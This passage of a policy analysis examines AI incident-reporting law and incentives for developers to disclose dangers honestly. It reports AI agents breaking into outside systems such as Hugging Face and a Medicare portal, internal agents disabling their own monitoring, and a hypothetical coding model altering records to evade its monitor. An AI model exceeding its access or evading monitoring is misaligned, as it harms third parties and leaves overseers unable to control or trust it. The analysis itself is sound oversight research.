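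The Midas Project has also questioned a Google release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

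If that inference is right, Google may have published a required transparency report a week late. Even if the spokesperson was right, Google would have had to publish a report if the update counted as a substantial modification. An outsider can't settle this without knowing which model Google was running.

### How long companies took to disclose the 2026 incidents

The break-ins of 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly developers disclose events when the law doesn't clearly require it. The delays in the table run from the event to the company's public acknowledgment or, in the Australian case, to when the company told the government. Medicare is Australia's public health-insurance scheme.

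| Incident | When it happened | What followed | Delay | Did an AI law require a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so the next day | 8 to 10 days | Not under SB 53, according to California; unclear in the EU |
| OpenAI's agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August and told the Australian government on 10 September | 10 to 14 weeks | Probably not under SB 53; unclear in the EU |
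| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Probably not under SB 53; unclear in the EU |
| A breach involving Google's AI | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | Three to five months | Probably not under SB 53; unclear in the EU |

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably excluded all four. The European position is less clear, because a company that signed the Code could argue that a breach wasn't serious or that the model wasn't yet on the European market. The AI Office may also have received reports that the public doesn't know about. Neither SB 53 nor the Code required any of these companies to tell the public.

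Part of each delay is the time a company took to notice the problem. OpenAI needed at least a week to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack, then announced it within a day. State attorneys general wrote to the company that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much, because the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI discovered the problem.

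The Australian case is different because OpenAI knew about the incident for at least ten days before it told the government. Suppose SB 53 had covered the incident. A report on 10 September would have met California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 31 August, but would have been 25 days late if OpenAI had discovered it on 1 August. In either case, the report would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

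For Anthropic and Google, these dates don't show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure. Google's case is still more worrying for anyone relying on voluntary disclosure, because the company confirmed the breach only after journalists had reported it. OpenAI's later admission of more than 80 losses of control also suggests that other incidents have not become public.

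### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

SB 53 makes the promises in a company's safety framework binding, so it matters whether anyone notices when the company removes one. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks, traced individual commitments through 12 revisions, and compared the changes with what each company had announced.

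Suppose a company that promised to test every new model for cyberattack skills now promises to test only its largest ones. If it announces that it has narrowed its cyber testing, Zhu counts the change as announced. If it announces only that it has "updated" its testing commitments, readers know where to look but not what changed, so he counts the change as partly announced. If it doesn't mention testing, he counts the change as silent.

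Companies published some account of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies fully announced 36%, partly announced 34% and didn't mention 30%. Across all 12 revisions, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were less likely to fully announce a change that weakened a commitment (30%) than one that strengthened it (48%).

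Some of the lost details would have helped a regulator. Google DeepMind's definition of a danger level for AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A regulator can at least try to check whether the rate has doubled, but it is much easier to dispute what counts as "substantially accelerating".

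The share of changes that companies didn't fully announce was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused the increase, and the two groups contain mostly different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

These figures don't show that companies broke the law, because SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but not to list each commitment it changed. A company can explain why it wanted more flexibility without identifying which commitments it loosened.

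xAI is a possible exception. Zhu found 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision, more than half of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no account of the revision by the company. If the revision was material under SB 53, xAI had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a violation, and his definition of a material change applies to single commitments, whereas the statute applies to the framework as a whole.

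The exact percentages depend on difficult judgments. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did the independent rechecks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the documents independently. The rechecks led him to move 84 changes from "silent" to "partly announced". That greatly reduced the share of changes that companies hadn't mentioned at all, but not the share they hadn't fully announced.

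### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known revision in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a danger level before the matching safeguards were ready. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the new version, 3.0, of which Anthropic didn't mention 27. One of the unmentioned changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

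Anthropic weakened its promises the month after SB 53 took effect and made them legally binding, but its staff gave competition as the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Competition could explain all of these changes, though that doesn't rule out some influence from the law.

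The law's influence is clearer in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect in order to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this account, Anthropic put its detailed promises in a voluntary document and its vaguer ones in the document that California can enforce. This is the best evidence so far that a reporting law can lead a company to promise less in writing. However, Gallagher works for a campaign group, and a company might also want a separate legal document for ordinary administrative reasons.

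It also makes the first theory less likely. If the pause promise was already outside the document that SB 53 enforces, the law gave Anthropic less reason to drop it. The law still applied to the promise in part, however, because its ban on misleading statements covers voluntary documents too.

Outsiders can't fully check how Anthropic's compliance document has changed. The company has published a list of the changes in four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the text of the first three.

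### Does acting on reports make them less candid?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for the revision. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have had to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky said he didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

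This is unusually direct testimony that attaching a burdensome consequence to a company's own finding can bias that finding. Anthropic had imposed this consequence on itself, but an official order against a single company's model would create much the same pressure. An order that applied to every developer with a similar model would create less pressure, since no competitor could benefit from it.

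xAI's experience with a numerical limit is also suggestive. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One result just under the limit proves nothing. But auditors in Gujarat also reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit, so an official would have good reason to ask someone else to repeat the test.

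*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if the fine is small and disclosure would expose it to much larger claims. The argument is about training data, where an honest list could help copyright owners sue. It could also apply to incident reports, since California's fines, like those Cruise paid, are small compared with the cost of losing a product. But the argument predicts behavior from incentives and doesn't show that developers have withheld incident reports.

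OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 fits neither view perfectly. After California subpoenaed it, OpenAI allegedly gave the Attorney General little that wasn't already public, but in October it still published the finding that its internal agents could disable their own monitoring. The Attorney General used that finding in his lawsuit, so OpenAI's publications in 2027 will be a better test of whether it has become more cautious.

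### What California's first summary can show

Cal OES's first summary of critical safety incidents, which will be the first official account of incidents reported under SB 53, is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a State of California page that tracks reports to the Legislature. The summary will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to compare an entry with what a particular company published.

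A low count of incidents would be hard to interpret. If Cal OES reports two for 2026, there may have been only two that met the definition, or developers may have missed others or decided that they didn't qualify. The known break-ins may not appear. Comparing the count with OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control would help. If the summary covers only a handful of incidents from the whole industry, the definition excludes most of what at least one developer considers a loss of control.

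A high number wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign either. Documented reports of AI incidents are rising, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but more people are also using AI and looking for its failures. Reports can also increase because people become more willing to file them, as happened with Danish air traffic controllers. Whether the number is high or low, the summary won't show how many incidents developers left out.

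The summary will also contain little about problems that developers describe only in their confidential reports on in-house use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain, and proposes that they cover a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and who oversees it. Under that standard, the engineer's company would have to explain that its coding model had got round its monitor. Without it, the company could write that it had "identified and addressed a monitoring issue", and Cal OES might not realise there was anything to ask about.

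## Which rules would let regulators act on reports and still receive honest ones?

Developers are more likely to report a danger honestly if they would lose more by hiding it than by reporting it. California's $1 million fine is far too small to ensure that when a company could lose its product by reporting. Legislators could raise the fine, and the increase could be much smaller if outside auditors checked the companies and regulators had reported dangers independently tested before imposing any long restriction. Legislators would also have to require companies to test their models, because a company can't report a danger it never looked for.

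### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a company finds a danger in its model and knows that officials will restrict the model if they learn of it, which would cost the company R. If the company doesn't report the danger, officials find out anyway with probability p, and the company then loses R and pays a fine, F. A company that cares only about money will report if R is no more than p(R + F).

If the restriction would cost $200 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine has to be at least $800 million. The company then chooses between losing $200 million for certain and a 20% chance of losing $1 billion (the fine plus the cost of the restriction), which is the same on average. With a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, the company would report only if the chance of detection were above 99%. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million a day. Over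 a year those could reach $365 million, and the company would lose less on average by reporting once the chance of detection was above about 35%.

A much smaller fine is enough if a report doesn't always lead to a restriction. Suppose the official sends the reported model to an independent laboratory and restricts it only if it fails the laboratory's test. If the company thinks the model will fail with probability q, reporting costs it qR on average. With a 20% chance of detection, the $1 million fine is enough when q is about 20% or less, because hiding costs about $40 million on average and reporting costs about that much or less.

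The basic idea comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which adds self-reporting to the usual economic model of law enforcement, where officials catch only some offenders. The paper finds that officials save money because they don't have to track down people who report themselves, and that those people benefit from facing a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one. A cautious company might value that certainty enough to report even if the fine for hiding were somewhat below $800 million.

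Regulators can easily apply this idea to fines by offering a discount to anyone who reports. They can't reduce a ban in the same way if anything less would leave a dangerous model in use, but a narrower order is sometimes enough. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $200 million, while limiting it to vetted customers would cost $40 million. A regulator could accept the limit if the company had reported the danger, and withdraw the model if the company had hidden it. This difference would be justified because a company that hid the danger is harder to trust to run the limited version.

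### Why a company might avoid testing

The offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model already know what they have done, but a developer often has to run expensive tests to learn what its AI system can do. A duty to report the results gives the developer a reason not to run the tests.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a case at the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado. During a costly review of its own operations, Coors found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors had disclosed, although it would never have known about the violations without the company's review. The case might well have discouraged other brewers from reviewing their own operations.

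An AI company could make the same calculation. Suppose a test for cyberattack skills costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of a reassuring result, which would bring in $30 million of extra sales, and a 20% chance of a bad one. If the company can keep a bad result to itself, it gains $22 million on average by running the test. If it has to report a bad result and would then lose $200 million, it loses $18 million on average by running the test, so it doesn't run it.

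Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed a general version of this problem for companies that sell to consumers. Without a duty to disclose, a company publishes good results and stays quiet about bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested. Companies therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary, and the public learns more good news but less bad news. Polinsky and Shavell found that either system can be better for society, but that if the government could perfectly control how much companies tested, it should require disclosure.

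No government can specify perfectly what companies must test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A law that only required AI developers to "test for cyberattack skills" would leave similar gaps, because a company could comply with a small budget, poor tools and the model's safeguards switched on. A useful testing requirement would have to cover those choices, and regulators would have to update it as models and testing methods changed.

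Heavier fines alone don't remove a company's incentive to avoid investigating, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, because an investigation leaves documents that make the company easier to catch. In their example, the regulator discovers a harm 30% of the time if the company has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. Suppose the harm amounts to $30 million and the fine is $100 million. A company that has investigated has the right incentive to fix the harm, because it would pay an average of $30 million if it didn't. A company that hasn't investigated would pay an average of only $15 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico would therefore double the fine for companies that didn't investigate.

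The regulator may not know which companies those are, so the two economists suggest looking at how it discovered the violation. In their example, when the regulator catches a company that has investigated, it finds a revealing internal document 70% of the time. When it catches one that hasn't, it finds such a document only 20% of the time. It could therefore charge a low fine when it finds a document and a high one when it doesn't. (The paper gives these fines as a third of the harm and eight times the harm, but its sums work only if the first is one and a third.)

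For AI, this would mean fining a company less if its own logs and test reports show what its agents did, and more if it learned of a break-in from the victim, as OpenAI says it did. If officials punish companies mainly for what their own records reveal, the companies will keep fewer records. Prosecutors would still find the lower fine strange, since they usually treat a document proving that a company knew about a problem as the worst evidence against it.

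Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for any harm that a company would have chosen to fix if it had known. A developer might pay this fine if its supposedly isolated test environment was connected to the internet and a short, cheap check would have revealed the connection.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI wants California to add a monitoring duty to SB 53, which would be a limited duty to look for problems. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published its request on 21 August 2026 and was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

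The duty would make it harder for a company to say honestly that it hadn't noticed an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it covers only conduct that threatens someone else's systems and data. The engineer's coding model altered her own company's records, so this part of the proposal wouldn't require the company to look for such behaviour. It also wouldn't require the company to test whether a model can help design a pathogen.

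Monitoring software also misses incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those were probably ordinary service faults. A model that rewrites its monitor's records would be harder to catch, so a duty to look for incidents should also require someone to check that the monitor works.

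### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company cares only about the restriction and the fine. But customers may punish a company more severely than a court would for hiding a danger. If exposure would also cost the company $300 million in lost business, the fine needed in the first example falls from $800 million to $500 million. Concern for its reputation can also stop a company from reporting, if it expects the report to leak and frighten customers.

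The developer's loss also depends on whether its competitors are restricted. Suppose $50 million of the $200 million loss is sales missed during the restriction, and $150 million comes from customers who move to a rival and never return. If the official restricts every model with the same dangerous ability, those customers have no better model to switch to. The loss falls to about $50 million, and the fine needed falls to $200 million. The official can do this only if the rivals' models are similar, and finding out usually requires testing them.

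The model also depends on a clear duty to report. Under SB 53, however, a company can argue that its AI model's deception didn't demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If a court would accept that argument half the time, the company expects to pay only half the fine when officials find out, so the fine has to double to $1.6 billion to compensate. Legislators could avoid doubling the fine by defining the phrase more clearly, which would be much easier.

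Finally, the chance of detection depends partly on company staff, any of whom may disclose a false report. Many companies also obey laws they would profit from breaking, and an executive who might go to prison for a false report has more than the company's money to consider. The $800 million figure is therefore probably too high for most companies, but it is a reasonable guide for one that would lose a great deal by reporting honestly and expects a false report to go undetected.

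Each remedy in the table changes at least one part of the calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavier fines for hiding | Raises F | Can punish honest mistakes harshly |
| Leniency for prompt reports | Lowers the cost of reporting | Weakens the incentive to prevent the danger |
| Use bars | Lower the cost of reporting | Officials or victims lose evidence |
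| A separate recipient | Lowers the risk that a report leads to punishment | Urgent warnings may arrive late |
| Tests before restrictions | Lower q | The model may stay in use during the test |
| Outside auditors | Raise p | Few qualified auditors, who may depend on the developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises p | Companies may tell fewer employees |

### Heavier fines for hiding a danger

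A fine based on a company's size can get closer to the necessary amount than a fixed one. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which comes to $800 million for a company with a turnover of about $27 billion, but a smaller developer could still find it cheaper to hide a danger.

Less obviously, daily fines can discourage a company from reporting late, because the amount it owes grows each day. Suppose a company has hidden a danger for 200 days and owes $1 million for each of them. If it confesses, it pays the $200 million fine and loses another $200 million from the restriction. If it keeps quiet for the rest of the year and has a 35% chance of detection, it expects to lose about $198 million. The company now has reason to stay quiet, even if the daily fine was just large enough to make it report on the first day. The law could prevent this by cancelling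 most of the accumulated fine for a company that comes forward before officials start asking questions.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues proposed this for a voluntary system, but it could also help a regulator whose only other option is a long lawsuit. The amount would have to depend on the developer's size, because a bond large enough to matter to OpenAI would be far too large for a start-up.

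Very large fines could also make reports worse. A company that might owe $800 million for leaving something out will probably send officials every odd event in its logs, with lawyers' caveats attached. Officials would then need enough staff to find the important report among hundreds of trivial ones. Kolt and colleagues would reserve legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would at least protect a company that made a reasonable mistake.

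### Leniency for prompt reports

Leniency helps most when a report exposes a company to large penalties besides the restriction. Suppose the company would also owe $100 million under California's Unfair Competition Law. If it must pay that even if it reports promptly, the fine for hiding must be at least $1.2 billion. If the state waives the $100 million for companies that report promptly, a fine of $700 million is enough.

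Several proposals for AI include leniency for those who report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the approach that SB 53 follows, notes that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, rules that protect people who report from some of the legal consequences. Kolt and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or credit with regulators for good faith.

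Near misses, such as the engineer's finding, are the best reports to protect first, because nobody has been hurt and so nobody loses a claim for compensation. If the protection also covered harm that had already happened, Hugging Face might have had to pay for the damage from an attack by OpenAI's agents just because OpenAI had reported the attack promptly.

Critics object that leniency lets companies leave known dangers in place. The best-developed version of this argument comes from environmental law. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite a 1996 article in which Dana argued that immunity for violations found in a company's own audit would weaken its incentive to prevent and fix them. If an AI company knows that an early report will excuse almost anything, it can release a model with weak safeguards and report the problems as they appear.

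Some evidence supports the critics' argument. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different US states between 1989 and 2003, when many states were passing laws to protect companies that audited themselves. Limited immunity, and privilege for audit documents, tended to reduce toxic pollution and the need for inspections. Sweeping immunity increased both, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to companies having less incentive to prevent pollution. States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may account for part of these results.

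The EPA's policy of lower fines for companies that report themselves shows how regulators can act on reports while discouraging honest ones less. To qualify, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, a company has to disclose a violation within 10 days of discovering it, fix it within 60 days and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The agency gives the full reduction only if the company found the violation through a systematic programme, and 75% of it otherwise. A company that keeps committing the same violation gets no reduction.

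An AI law could copy most of this, though 60 days is too long to leave a model running that can break into hospitals. If the law waived only the punishment, as Danish aviation law does, an official could still order the engineer's company to disconnect its model. That would answer the critics' main objection, but it would leave R as high as before.

Pfaff and Sanchirico give another reason not to reward a report with fewer inspections. Companies might disclose their minor violations to keep the regulator from looking for serious ones. For example, a developer could report a dozen small monitoring faults and leave out a serious one.

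### Use bars

A use bar can remove almost all of the disadvantage to a company of reporting. If it also stops officials from using a report to restrict the model, as the one in the federal cyber-incident law might, they get honest reports they can't act on. A narrower bar would forbid using a report to punish the company or win damages, but allow using it to prevent further harm. This would affect a company's decision whether to report in much the same way as leniency.

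Some US states went further and protected the investigation behind the report. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* describes state laws under which documents from a company's regular environmental audits are neither open to the other side in a lawsuit nor admissible in court. By 2000, 21 states had some version of this privilege. It addresses the Coors problem because a company can investigate without creating evidence against itself.

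The same privilege would be risky for AI. A developer's own tests are often the only evidence of what its model can do, and a company could label almost all of its safety work an audit. If the engineer had found the altered records during a "regular audit", the Attorney General might not be able to use her notes, even if the company had failed to report the alterations. A legislature that wanted to protect testing could grant the privilege only to companies that report what they find fully and promptly.

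### A separate recipient

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because it can't punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and crash investigators are separate bodies. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It cites Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes separating incident reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and setting up independent investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that EU aviation law already combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of people who report, so the two are compatible.

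For AI, an independent investigator could receive reports of near misses and publish the lessons without naming the company, but it would still have to pass some reports to an official who can restrict a model. If it passed on every report of a serious danger, a company with a dangerous model would be no better off than if it had reported to the official directly. Separating the investigator from the official would therefore protect a company most when it reports faults it has already fixed, and least when it reports faults that could justify a restriction.

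An investigator also needs legal protection of its own. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. In 2024 the board published a detailed account of a break-in at Microsoft, but it couldn't issue subpoenas and had no statute of its own guaranteeing its existence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a hack of US phone companies. Developers would have little reason to trust a promise of confidentiality from a body that a new administration could easily abolish.

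Limiting who sees which information is often easier than dividing up the institutions. Kolt and colleagues would send details of how a developer built its model only to government, while other developers and outside experts would receive information about risks and safeguards. A developer would get other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. They would also remove the company's name from damaging reports before sharing them with competitors, but let the government see it. This protects trade secrets and reputations while still letting officials know which model is dangerous.

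Privacy and usefulness still conflict. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, with more detail available for reproducing an incident or for a court case. A category such as "interference with monitoring" might be enough for a public database, but an official deciding whether to restrict the engineer's coding model would need to know which records it altered, how, and for how long.

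### Tests before restrictions

If officials normally respond to a report by testing the model, they won't ban a safe model just because its developer was cautious. Kolt and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement, in which government experts who receive a report about national security risks could propose further tests. But whether this makes developers more candid depends on what happens to those that hide a danger.

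In the earlier calculation, a company that reports a danger gets a test, while one that hides it is certain to lose its model if officials find out. If both companies got the same test, a $1 million fine would no longer be enough. With a 20% chance of failing the test, the fine would have to be $160 million. That is still much less than $800 million, but the rule works far better if officials don't wait for a test before restricting a company that hid the danger. Officials could justify this because a company caught hiding one result may also have hidden others, though a court might want more evidence for a long restriction.

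With a small fine, officials would also hear mostly from companies that have doubts about their models, and not from those that have confirmed a danger. Suppose the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A company that sees an 11% chance that its model is dangerous expects to fail about 19% of the time. Reporting costs it about $38 million on average, slightly less than hiding, so it reports. A company that is 74% sure its model is dangerous expects to fail about 69% of the time. Reporting would cost it about $138 million on average, so it keeps quiet unless the fine reaches about $490 million.

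Testing also takes time. If a laboratory needs three weeks to test a model that can write working cyberattacks, the model might stay in use during that time. An official could impose a narrow limit during the test, such as switching off the most dangerous functions or disconnecting the model from sensitive systems. Because the limit would further burden developers who report, it should end automatically unless the results justify extending it.

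### Outside auditors

Even a fairly small amount of auditing can make a hidden danger much more likely to be discovered. Suppose the engineer's coding model altered records on 21 days in a year, and an auditor picks 10 days at random and compares the company's records with a copy that the model can't reach. The chance of picking at least one of the 21 days is about 45%. If the auditor can recognise the changes, the fine needed in the first example falls from $800 million to about $244 million. Fines of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, which is more than enough.

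Audits also work well with tests. At a 45% chance of detection, a fine of about $107 million, rather than $490 million, would lead even the company that is 74% sure its model is dangerous to report, as long as it believed it would lose the model if it hid the danger. So a legislature might get honest reports of confirmed dangers with a fine that large developers could pay without going bankrupt.

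These figures depend on the auditor being honest. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the company shouldn't choose or pay the auditor, and Kolt and colleagues propose independent auditors approved by regulators. With approval alone, a developer could still pick the most lenient approved firm, so the regulator should also assign the auditor.

People outside the company can help find hidden incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are often spread among cloud companies, customers and businesses that build products on a model, and that none of them sees all of the signs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* would support independent incident databases as a check on what the industry reports. These sources would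 be most useful for break-ins, where someone outside the company has noticed something.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees are often the only witnesses to misbehaviour inside a company. If 22 people know about a hidden danger and each has a 1% chance of telling an official, the chance that at least one tells is about 20%. With 100 people, it is about 63%. These figures assume that each employee decides independently, which is unlikely in a company where everyone fears the same manager. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman, yet California's motor vehicle department said it had learned this from another agency.

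Legal protection could make employees more willing to talk. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the engineer but excludes a salesperson who heard about the altered records. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, though an earlier, broader draft bill included some.

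A reward might persuade people whom protection alone would not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not make up for losing a career at one of the few companies that train frontier models. If the fine were $107 million, the reward could be over $30 million. A reward that large would attract false claims as well as true ones, so officials would need to check each tip against the logs before acting.

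A company that worries about whistleblowers may tell fewer employees about its test results or run fewer tests. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention that an internal review can make a company easier to catch, for example through tips from employees who took part. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a duty to test. That duty should also specify who in the company must see the results, so that managers can't keep an engineer's finding to themselves.
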